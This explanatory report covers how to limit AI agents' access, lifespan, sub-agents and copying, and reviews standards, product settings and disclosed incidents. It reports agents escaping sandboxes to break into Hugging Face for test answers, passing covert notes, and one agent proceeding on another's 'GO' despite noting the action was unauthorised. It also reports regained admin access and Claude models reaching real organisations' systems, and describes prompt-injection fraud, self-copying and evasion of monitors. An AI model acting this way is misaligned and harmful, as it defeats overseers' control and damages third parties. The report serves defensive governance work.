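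Governments can compel others to act. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026), a Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress after OpenAI models hacked another AI company in July. The bill would let the authorities order the shutdown of AI systems that significantly threaten public safety. Such an order could work well against a hosted model, because the company that runs it can comply, but copies on hijacked devices may have no company running them.

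### The case against registries

With a register, the authorities would already know whom to contact if something went wrong. The objections concern cost, surveillance and agents that never register.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that strict licensing or disclosure rules could delay useful systems and drive developers to other countries. The United States has ruled out mandatory licensing or advance clearance for new models. They would therefore limit government's role to running or accrediting the register and requiring registration from agents that deal with government. This would be much less burdensome than universal licensing, but a company that never deals with government could ignore the register unless its customers or banks insisted on registration.

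To limit surveillance, the proposed public record would reveal neither personal identities nor commercial terms. Someone must still be able to connect each entry to a responsible person, or the register could not be used to establish liability. AULA also keeps records of agents' decisions and approvals, which could reveal who does business with whom. The register's operator would also have considerable power, because revoking an agent's registration could shut its owner out of ordinary trade. Blycha and colleagues want the people who control the register to owe duties like those of officers of a court, but they leave open how it should be governed.

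The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will register agents that criminals run or agents that have escaped their deployers. Blycha and colleagues reply that delay makes the problem worse, because agents created before a register exists leave no record of who made them, and nobody can trace their copies. That is a reason to start early if a register is worth having, but the most dangerous copies are still the least likely to be on it. A register is more useful for protecting the organisations that check it than for finding every copy.

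A lighter alternative would be common standards that let an agent prove whom it acts for and what the limits of its authority are. Blycha and colleagues cite a letter to the UK's AI minister in which three British AI researchers recommend such standards. A bank could then turn away an agent that lacks this proof, without having to consult a central list. But the bank would not learn how many other copies exist, so it could not tell when copies with valid proof had exceeded a limit on their number.

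## Which standards and official guidance call for these limits?

A government or an industry body would need to run a shared register of agents. So far, official bodies have mostly published voluntary advice, much of it since the start of 2026. Most of this advice covers what agents may access. Some of it is for organisations that use agents, such as the invoice firm, and the rest is for companies that train and test models. Rules on copying are mainly for those companies.

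### NIST's questions and tenets

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft sets no requirements. In it, the center requests comments on a possible demonstration project and asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". It also asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how to revoke its keys, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to it.

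Booth and colleagues also ask about combined data. Suppose an employee is allowed to see individual invoices but not the firm's total debts. An agent that adds up the invoices for the employee reveals that total without reading anything forbidden. Checking each request separately would miss this.

The concept paper does not discuss sub-agents or copying, and it leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. It considers several standards, including SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts across many systems. With SCIM, the invoice firm might be able to remove its agent's accounts from the mail server, ledger and payment system in one operation.

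The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST used them in its August article on agent identity, which warned of consent fatigue. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, the article also says that an agent that runs only briefly should have equally short-lived credentials, and that a deployer can approve a "flight plan" in advance and stop an agent that departs from it. The invoice agent's written policy works in much the same way.

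On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model that selects which actions to attempt, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

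NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to the risk. Stopping a confused deputy, for instance, takes several. In the invoice fraud, a record of delegation would show only that the agent was working for the firm. Least privilege denies the agent the release tool, separate rules prevent the hidden text from changing the policy, and a deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same request, rejects the new bank account.

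NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For example, a service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer will accept a revoked token until it expires. The standard for exchanging tokens also does not require a sub-agent's token to grant narrower permissions than its parent's.

The demonstration project is meant to close such gaps. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists it as soliciting comments and has yet to provide a project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use as their term for AI, whatever its level of ability.) In September, the centre outlined a demonstration with agents that develop and operate software, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The project is due to end with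 a practice guide containing example systems and build details. Until then, a firm can design its systems to follow the tenets but has no official test of whether it meets them.

### Advice for organisations that use agents

The most detailed advice for a company like the invoice firm dates from May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies in the other four countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance.

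The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the invoice agent, since suppliers' bank details are sensitive. The firm could reply that an agent is low-risk if it can draft payments but not release them. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages, so the firm might begin with an agent that only compares invoices with orders, and let it draft payments once it has a good record.

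The agencies recommend that a central policy service authorise each action. They include time limits in the same permission. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes their advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". An agent with indefinite access to a ledger would fail that standard even if the ledger were the only data it needed.

Each agent should also have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register of trusted agents. The organisation should regularly compare the register with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed. This comparison can reveal forgotten sub-agents or unauthorised copies running without an entry, as well as entries that may be due for retirement because no matching agent is running. But the register would not stop a copy that used the original agent's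 key, because that key is listed.

The agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents in ways operators cannot always see. They recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges or "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The second part could mean either that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval if it supplies an expiry time and a record.

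The invoice firm satisfies both readings if it approves three sub-agents in advance, gives each an expiry time and records which agent started it. A firm whose agents start sub-agents whenever they like would satisfy only the looser reading. Neither reading limits the number of sub-agents, so an agent could start hundreds if each had an expiry time and a record of which agent started it.

The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model and read the same email. For a disputed invoice, the firm would do better to rely on its account check and an employee.

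None of this is compulsory. The US National Security Agency says organisations using agents, including those in the defence sector, "are encouraged" to adopt the measures. Many would struggle to do so. According to figures from Kiteworks, a security company, cited by Zuplo, 63 per cent of organisations could not enforce limits on the purposes an agent serves and 60 per cent could not quickly terminate a misbehaving one. Kiteworks has an interest in finding such problems, but surveys by other companies also found that few organisations reliably retire their agents.

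ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, but auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. It covers AI in general, so organisations have to work out how it applies to agents. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) proposes that organisations register agents and review them periodically, that temporary agents expire automatically, and that continued access for long-lived agents be justified regularly. These are one article's suggestions, and a certified firm could choose different controls. An auditor might ask the invoice firm to show that it follows its own eight-hour rule, even though the standard does not set that limit.

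### Advice for companies that train and test agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents when companies train or evaluate agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are mainly for developers testing highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. They may also apply to deployers.

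They centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review contrasts this, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, with an ordinary cyber security incident, where a computer system is the target. The same event can be both, for instance when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's system.

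The agencies call for familiar access rules, namely least privilege, a strict network allowlist and a monitored gateway for any connection the agent needs. They also call for single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after a run. They tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is a reason not to rely on one allowlist being perfect.

Standards and guidance address an agent's lifespan mainly through persistence, which in computer security means the ways a program can keep running, or get back in, after someone has removed it. An agent might leave code that restarts it or reopens its access later. Operators should map and restrict these routes before a run, then remove any that an agent has used in an incident.

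The agencies single out the copying of model weights and unmonitored inference, which means running a model outside the operator's monitoring. Unmonitored inference matters because an agent can set up a copy that runs on another model's weights, as Claude agents did with Qwen's in Air and colleagues' break-in experiments. An agent could also move its instruction files elsewhere and use a model offered online. Both cases involve unmonitored inference, and a rule that covered only the developer's own weights would miss them.

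The advice is less specific about what to do. It calls for "particular attention" rather than a ban, and operators still have to choose the controls, such as keeping the model weights out of the sandbox, limiting the size of outgoing transfers, or blocking access to outside model providers.

If an incident happens, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether they were involved. It should also revoke any credentials the agent accessed and rebuild compromised environments. Pausing similar agents makes sense because, if one of the invoice firm's sub-agents has followed a fraudulent instruction, the other two may have read the same email.

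Before restarting, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also confirm that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. Incidents during training need extra care, because a poorly designed recovery could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised only the escapes its monitors caught, the model might learn to escape unnoticed.

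Some of these limits conflict with the need to preserve evidence. Investigators may need the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, and the environment where the incident happened. The operator may therefore have to make extra copies of the weights, even just after an agent has tried to copy them without authorisation. It also needs to save the contents of a single-use machine before discarding it. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their privacy and data-retention rules before an incident.

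The practices are voluntary and are not legal guidance, but operators must still meet any reporting duties in existing law. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. If so, they could affect lawsuits and contracts without becoming law. Congress is considering a narrower but compulsory rule. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

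### What critics say the October practices leave out

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect organisations affected by escaped agents. Four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised acts by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. The co-founder's own tally of company reports and documented cases suggests that the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them.

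The practices call for developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts. But a notice is of limited use to a company that has not prepared for one. The Mitiga co-founder points out that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so they would have six days left to save records from the day of a breach if they were notified after 84 days, and would already have lost those records after four months.

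The developer should revoke the credentials "under the organization's control", but an affected company still has to cancel its own tokens and look for anything the agent left behind.

The second criticism is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but not the identity systems that issue and check credentials. Those systems can show which token an agent used and what each service allowed it to do. If the invoice agent tampered with its harness's log, the payment system would still have its own record of every draft.

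A specialist at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, is more favourable in a sponsored article summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The specialist considers identity the strongest part of the practices, although the word rarely appears in them, because they draw on least privilege and credential management. ExecutiveGov also notes that they refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. Both critics work for companies that sell security products. Their views are compatible, because the practices call for limiting and revoking credentials but leave identity logs off the list of things to monitor. A company following the practices could easily add those logs.

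Both specialists also object to the definition of a control incident, which excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. The agencies count those actions as instructed because an attacker instructed them. The invoice fraud would therefore not be a control incident, even if the agent had released the payment. The exclusion is partly reasonable, since security teams already have procedures for attacks. But a team responding to an incident may not know for days whether the agent read a hidden instruction. The team should contain the agent the same way in either case and classify the incident later.

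NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and develop guidance for incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plans follow a workshop in May 2026, where participants discussed how isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified three areas needing more attention: credential revocation, more detailed monitoring, and containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Progress in these areas would address much of the criticism about identity.

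### European law and other frameworks

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it regulates AI models and systems in general and has no separate rules for agents. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on developers whose models pose "systemic risk" (risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole). Those developers must evaluate their models, reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model's autonomy and the tools it can use are among the criteria for deciding whether these duties apply. The Act's preamble also lists models copying themselves as a risk to consider.

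The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists self-replication among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. Developers that follow it must also report a serious security breach in which a model copies its own weights out of their systems, within five days of learning of it. Developers that reject the code must comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

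Neither text forbids a developer to release a model just because it can copy itself. The duties fall on the developer, so the invoice firm does not take them on by using somebody else's model.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and since updated, is voluntary and written for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment, and to decide which actions need human approval.

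OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes abuse of identity and privileges, and its entry on rogue agents mentions self-replication. It also suggests defences, but it has no legal force. The internet standards drafts by Zehavi and by Prasad and colleagues are narrower. They would improve how systems describe permissions and record delegation, but they are not binding and lapse after six months unless renewed.

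### Why access gets the most attention

| Document | Access | Lifespan | Sub-agents | Copying | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper, February 2026 | Asks how to set least privilege | Asks about revoking keys and identities that last for one task | No rule | No rule | None: a draft for comment |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Least privilege, with a decision on each action | Permissions limited in time; expiry for delegated authority | Recorded chain of delegation | Indirect: refuse agents missing from the register | Voluntary |
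| US incident practices, October 2026 | Least privilege and a strict network allowlist | Shutdown, revocation and removal of persistence | Indirect: pause and investigate similar agents | Particular attention to copied weights and unmonitored inference | Voluntary |
| NIST tenets, October 2026 | Minimal | Temporary and revocable | Indirect: trace each agent to whoever launched it | Indirect: a distinct identity for each agent | Voluntary |
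| ISO/IEC 42001 | General controls | General life-cycle controls | No specific rule | No specific rule | Voluntary, with certification |
| EU AI Act and code | Tools and autonomy help decide which models face extra duties | No expiry rule | No specific rule | Assess self-replication; report escaped weights | The Act binds developers; the code is voluntary |

Access is the best-covered limit in the table, while copying has few direct rules. However, the only binding law in the table is one of the few texts that mention self-replication, so the subject has more legal force than the number of documents suggests. Rules on sub-agents are almost as scarce as rules on copying. Several documents call for a record of who delegated what, but no rule in the table limits how many sub-agents an agent may start.

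One reason for the pattern is that guidance on access could draw on decades of earlier material. Least privilege dates from the 1970s, and all six standards listed in NIST's concept paper identify programs or control what they may reach. Those standards generally assume that an administrator, or software under an administrator's control, creates each account. They are less helpful when a program creates another program on its own.

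The same history affects how the documents treat lifespan. Tokens already have a field for an expiry time, so a rule about temporary access is easy to write and check. An agent's memory has no equivalent field, nor does a job it has scheduled on another system. The October practices cover more of these cases because they were written with agents that had already escaped a limit in mind.

Copying also seemed a remote danger until 2026, when researchers first showed agents breaking into a server and installing working copies of themselves there. Some of this guidance was already being written or had been published by then.

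Most deployers use a model that another company hosts, so their agents cannot read its weights, and it makes sense to direct rules about weights mainly at developers. But this leaves a gap for firms that run open-weight models on their own servers. If the invoice firm did so, its agent could copy the weights, yet most of the advice on protecting them would be meant for developers. The firm could still adopt the October practices and watch for any model that runs outside its monitoring.

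## What do developers and deployers write down before an agent starts?

Government agencies advise deployers to limit an agent's access and lifespan, but leave deployers to set the exact limits and find software to enforce them. The company General Magic built such software in the 1990s, before agents ran on language models.

### Telescript's permits

General Magic's Telescript was a programming language for mobile agents, which were programs with no AI model. A mobile agent could stop on one computer, move across a network with its data and resume on another. The second computer's owner was then running a stranger's program and needed a way to restrain it.

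General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) gives each running program a permit, mainly to stop it from using more computing and communication than intended. Several of the permit's fields closely resemble the invoice agent's limits.

| Permit field | What it limits | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| age | Seconds since the program's creation | The eight-hour lease |
| charges | Spending, in units called teleclicks | The budget for drafts |
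| canCreate | Creating another program | The rule on sub-agents |
| canSend | Making clones and sending them elsewhere | The ban on copying |
| canGrant | Widening certain other programs' permits | The rule on who may change the limits |

A new program's permit could not exceed its creator's, and any finite allowance came out of what the creator had left. If the invoice agent worked this way and had €12,000 left, it could give three sub-agents €4,000 each but would then have nothing for a fourth. Some current delegation systems don't check the total given to sub-agents.

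The network operator and the place where a program was running could each impose a permit too. Telescript's engine, the software that ran the programs, applied the lowest value among these permits for each field. If the creator's permit allowed 1,000 teleclicks, the network operator's allowed 500 and the place's set no limit, the program could use 500. If any permit forbade cloning, the program could not clone itself.

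A program that tried a forbidden action received an error and could continue. If it used up its lifetime or its allowance, the engine terminated it and did not restart it. A program could reserve part of its allowance for emergencies, much as the invoice agent's harness can reserve the last few minutes of a lease to finish an invoice.

Permits had no field for the number of children, so a program with an unlimited allowance could create any number of them. Permits also worked only inside Telescript engines. That limit mattered less than it would today, because Telescript programs could not run anywhere else, while a copied AI model can run on any suitable hardware.

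General Magic (1995) made the manual and development tools freely available that October. The company then turned to the web, and Pen-Based Computing describes its tools for building Telescript services there. But the web developed around programs that stay in one place and exchange messages, and Telescript never became a common standard. White, Helgeson and Steedman's patent on the technology has since expired.

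### Settings in two coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let users write limits in text files. The table draws on Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenAI's *Subagents* and sample configuration. These documents describe how the products are meant to work and are not evidence that the limits hold.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
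| Access | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools for each sub-agent | A sandbox, read-only by default |
| Asking a person | Depends on the permission mode | By default, the model decides when to ask |
| Levels of sub-agents | Three by default | One by default in May; no such setting in September's sample |
| Sub-agents at once | 20 by default | Six by default in May |
| Sub-agents in total | No limit | No setting listed |
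| Running time | An optional cap on turns | 30 minutes per worker by default in certain batch jobs |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what the sandbox allows from when Codex must stop and ask for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and network access is off by default. The default approval setting relies on the model's judgement, so a deployer should treat the sandbox as the limit and approval requests as an extra precaution.

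Some settings do less than their names suggest. Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so someone who types "maxturns" instead of "maxTurns" gets a sub-agent with no cap on turns and no error message, though recent versions record the mistake in a debug log. Even a correctly spelt cap only pauses the work, because Claude can resume the sub-agent afterwards. In Codex, a list of permitted web domains has no effect unless a separate network proxy feature is on, and the list doesn't cover web search or MCP servers.

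A sub-agent may also run under looser rules than its own file sets. If the main Claude Code session automatically accepts file edits, its sub-agents do too, whatever permission mode their files specify. Codex applies the permissions the user chose during the session to any new sub-agent, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. This is consistent with attenuation, but a reviewer who reads only the sub-agent's file could think the sub-agent is more restricted than it is.

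One setting can change another. In Claude Code, giving a sub-agent persistent memory automatically enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so someone who adds memory to a read-only reviewer should check whether it is still read-only.

Both products let administrators overrule users. If a user's setting conflicts with an administrator's rule, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the user, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. OpenAI's *Permissions* adds that once an administrator lists the permission profiles users may choose, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. In Claude Code, an administrator's definition of a sub-agent overrides a user's definition of the same name. Without an administrator's definition, anybody who can edit the sub-agent's file can change its limits during a session, because Claude Code picks up most edits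 within seconds.

### Identity records and agent cards

A firm with many agents also needs a central record of them. Blycha and colleagues mention Microsoft Entra Agent ID as one platform that organisations use to identify and authenticate agents and manage them over their lifetimes. In such a system, the invoice firm would record the agent's owner and the date its access ends, so other staff would know whom to contact.

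In A2A, a protocol agents use to send each other tasks, an agent's operator publishes an agent card listing the agent's name, skills, address and accepted forms of authentication. Other agents use the card to decide whether to send that agent work.

The card describes the agent but does not limit what it can do. If the invoice agent's card listed only "answer questions about invoices", the agent could still draft payments because its token allows it to. A firm that receives another company's card should treat it as that company's description of its product, and set its own limits on what the agent may do.

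### What developers disclose

A deployer can plan around a product's limits only if the developer documents them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but only nine had documented sandboxing, and eight had documented limits on what their tools could do.

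Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. There, the invoice firm might have to halt its customer-service agents to stop an agent that was drafting bad payments.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, which made 240 entries in all. They found nothing public for 135 of them, or 56 per cent. The share was 66 per cent for business platforms and 44 per cent for chat products. Businesses that buy agents for work like invoice processing therefore tend to get the least information. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing.

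These figures measure documentation, so some of the undocumented controls may exist, though a deployer can hardly rely on a stop control it cannot find in the documentation. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also predates the 2026 settings described above.

### A specification for the invoice agent

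The invoice firm's specification fits on one page. Its middle column lists rules the firm's software can enforce, and its right-hand column lists rules that depend on a person or the model.

| | Software can enforce | Only a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | | Match suppliers' invoices to orders and draft payments, and do nothing else |
| Owner | Suspend the agent if the finance manager leaves the staff directory | The finance manager reads alerts and answers for the agent |
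| Access | Read the invoices mailbox and the current supplier's ledger records. Draft payments only to the account on file and within the order's balance. No releasing payments, sending mail or contacting other addresses | The agent states which records it searched |
| Spending | €15,000 of drafts a day and €20 of model use, including sub-agents | The agent avoids unnecessary work |
| Expiry and renewal | Ten-minute tokens and an eight-hour lease, with no automatic renewal of the lease | An employee reads a summary of the last lease before starting a new one |
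| Memory | Delete notes after each batch unless an employee keeps them | The employee checks each note before keeping it |
| Sub-agents | Three at a time and 30 per lease, with none of their own. Each has narrower access and a ten-minute lease | The agent starts one only when the work needs it |
| Copying | No access to model weights, and no credentials for renting servers or opening model accounts | The agent does not try to copy itself |
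| Stopping | After any attempt to release a payment or contact an unlisted address, cancel the lease and tokens and freeze the drafts | Employees report anything odd |
| Changes | The agent cannot edit this page or the settings behind it. Any loosening needs approval from the finance manager and the head of IT | Both read what they approve |

The agent's stated purpose is a promise that software cannot enforce, because software can check whether a payment matches an order but not whether the agent is doing the job the firm intended. The purpose still belongs in the specification, since a reviewer needs to know what the agent is for to judge whether a permission is excessive.

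The copying rule holds only on systems the firm controls, and allowing a second full instance would also require the replication policy described earlier.

The stopping rule leaves out mismatched bank accounts because, if five mismatches stopped the agent, anyone could halt the firm's invoice processing by emailing five invoices with the wrong account number. A fraudster could still cause a stop by tricking the agent into contacting an unlisted address. But the agent would then have followed a hostile instruction, and the firm would probably rather lose a morning's work than let it continue.

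For each rule in the middle column, the firm should also record which component enforces it. The invoice firm's harness caps the number of sub-agents, deletes notes and detects the events that should stop the agent, so a single fault in the harness could disable all three. Eisenach and colleagues similarly list what each guarantee in their Amazon system depends on and what it leaves open. They prove that an agent's file tools cannot name a path outside its permitted folders, but the proof covers only the text of the path, so the system has to check separately for links that lead outside those folders.

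### Testing before release

The firm should test every enforceable rule with a request that ought to succeed and one that ought to fail. Testers can send the forbidden requests directly, as Muruaga did, so the result depends only on the control.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Draft €1,840 to the account on file | The payment system stores the draft |
| Draft €1,840 to a different account | The policy check refuses, and the invoice goes to a person |
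| Draft a second €1,840 against the same €1,840 order | The policy check refuses |
| Send "release payment" straight to the payment system with the agent's token | Error 403 |
| Start a fourth sub-agent while three are running | The harness refuses |
| Request a token one minute after the lease ends | The authorisation server refuses |
| Cancel the lease and tokens halfway through a batch | No new drafts after the expected delay, and existing drafts frozen |

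Anthropic gives an example of such a test for a sub-agent that should only read a database. Before each command runs, a script searches it for seven words that indicate a change, such as UPDATE and DELETE, and blocks the command if it finds one. To test the script, the user asks the sub-agent to run an UPDATE. This would reveal whether the user forgot to mark the script as executable, a common mistake on Mac and Linux computers that stops the script from blocking anything.

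Passing that test doesn't prove that the sub-agent can only read. A command to run a saved file of database instructions might contain none of the seven words, even if the file deletes everything. The script would also block a harmless search for the phrase "price update". The firm should therefore try other ways to cause the forbidden result, and run ordinary tasks to see what the rule blocks by mistake. A read-only database account would be a stronger control because it doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

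Claude Code's cap on simultaneous sub-agents also needs more than one test. When 20 are running, Claude Code won't start another, but it doesn't check the cap when resuming a finished one. A tester who only tried to start a twenty-first would wrongly conclude that the number could never exceed 20.

Promises about the model's behaviour need many more trials, because the model may behave differently each time. If it keeps a promise in all *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is:

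upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

A hundred trials without a failure lower the bound to about 3 per cent, and the firm would need 299 to get it below 1 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those the firm tested, and a fraudster will look for ones it didn't test.

### What should trigger a new review?

The firm should review the specification whenever it changes the model, the harness, the agent's instructions, a tool or a data source. It should also do so when the owner changes and after any incident or unexplained refusal.

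Software can detect many of these changes. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, a person must approve certain build files before an agent can use them. The approval applies to a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels it. The invoice firm could fingerprint its specification, settings, instructions and tool descriptions in the same way. Each morning, the authorisation server would compare the current fingerprint with the approved one and refuse a new lease if they differed.

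A fingerprint doesn't detect changes outside the files it covers. If a Claude Code sub-agent's file sets its model to "opus", the sub-agent may move to a new version of Opus while the file stays the same. Naming the exact version avoids this, but a session with fallback models can still switch models when the chosen one is unavailable. The harness should record which model ran, and the firm should test any fallback it allows.

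Suppliers can also change how a product behaves. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex started sub-agents only when a user explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI was letting ChatGPT delegate work without being asked at "Ultra", a setting available to some accounts. A firm that had relied on users to decide when to delegate would need a new review before turning that setting on. The invoice firm should read the release notes before each update, repeat its tests afterwards, and do a full review every few months in case it has missed something.

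Too many reviews could make the reviewers careless, as happens with permission prompts. The firm can reduce the number by requiring a second approval only for loosening a limit. The finance manager could then tighten a limit alone, for example by lowering the daily ceiling from €15,000 to €10,000.

Some of the most important changes may happen in the firm's data. When an employee adds a supplier to the ledger and opens an order, the agent can draft payments to a new account even though nobody has edited the specification. Fully reviewing every supplier would be impractical, so the firm should require a second employee to confirm each new or changed bank account before the agent can use it.

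## Do the limits hold when an agent finds a gap?

Even if the invoice firm tests every rule it has thought of, an agent may find a route that nobody anticipated. From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their own hacking tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had turned off safeguards that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking, to measure what the models could do. Drafting payments is much less risky work, but the incidents show in unusual detail how limits can fail when a capable agent has a reason to get round them.

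### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In OpenAI's test, agents had to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access and intended it to work alone. All the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

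| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the package service. An OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI cancels the agents' credentials and rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
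| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that ends the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The alert that led OpenAI to end the test therefore came 54 days after the first internet access and eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So the main source for the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June is its own account.

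The agents got past the network block even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox. The rule that agents should work alone was much weaker, because the shared credential OpenAI gave them for fetching software also let them leave notes for one another in the package service without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI also had software for monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

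OpenAI's first cleanup did not remove everything the agents had built up. Rebuilding the service erased their notes, but OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents were exchanging notes, and agents running that model soon found a new way to exchange them. Deleting stored memory does not remove what a model has learned in training. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

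The agents also treated one another as sources of authority. One agent noted in its reasoning that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first carried on as if it had received permission. Under the attenuation rule, the second agent had no permission to pass on, but nothing outside the models checked this. Some other agents refused to take part.

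Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the main model's weights and paused some training of newer models. It is adding separate layers of network isolation. It also now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June might have ended the test two weeks before the break-in.

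### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for months because Anthropic had not looked for such incidents. The review began on 23 July and found all three by the next day.

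That search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open, so the agents could go online without bypassing any barrier.

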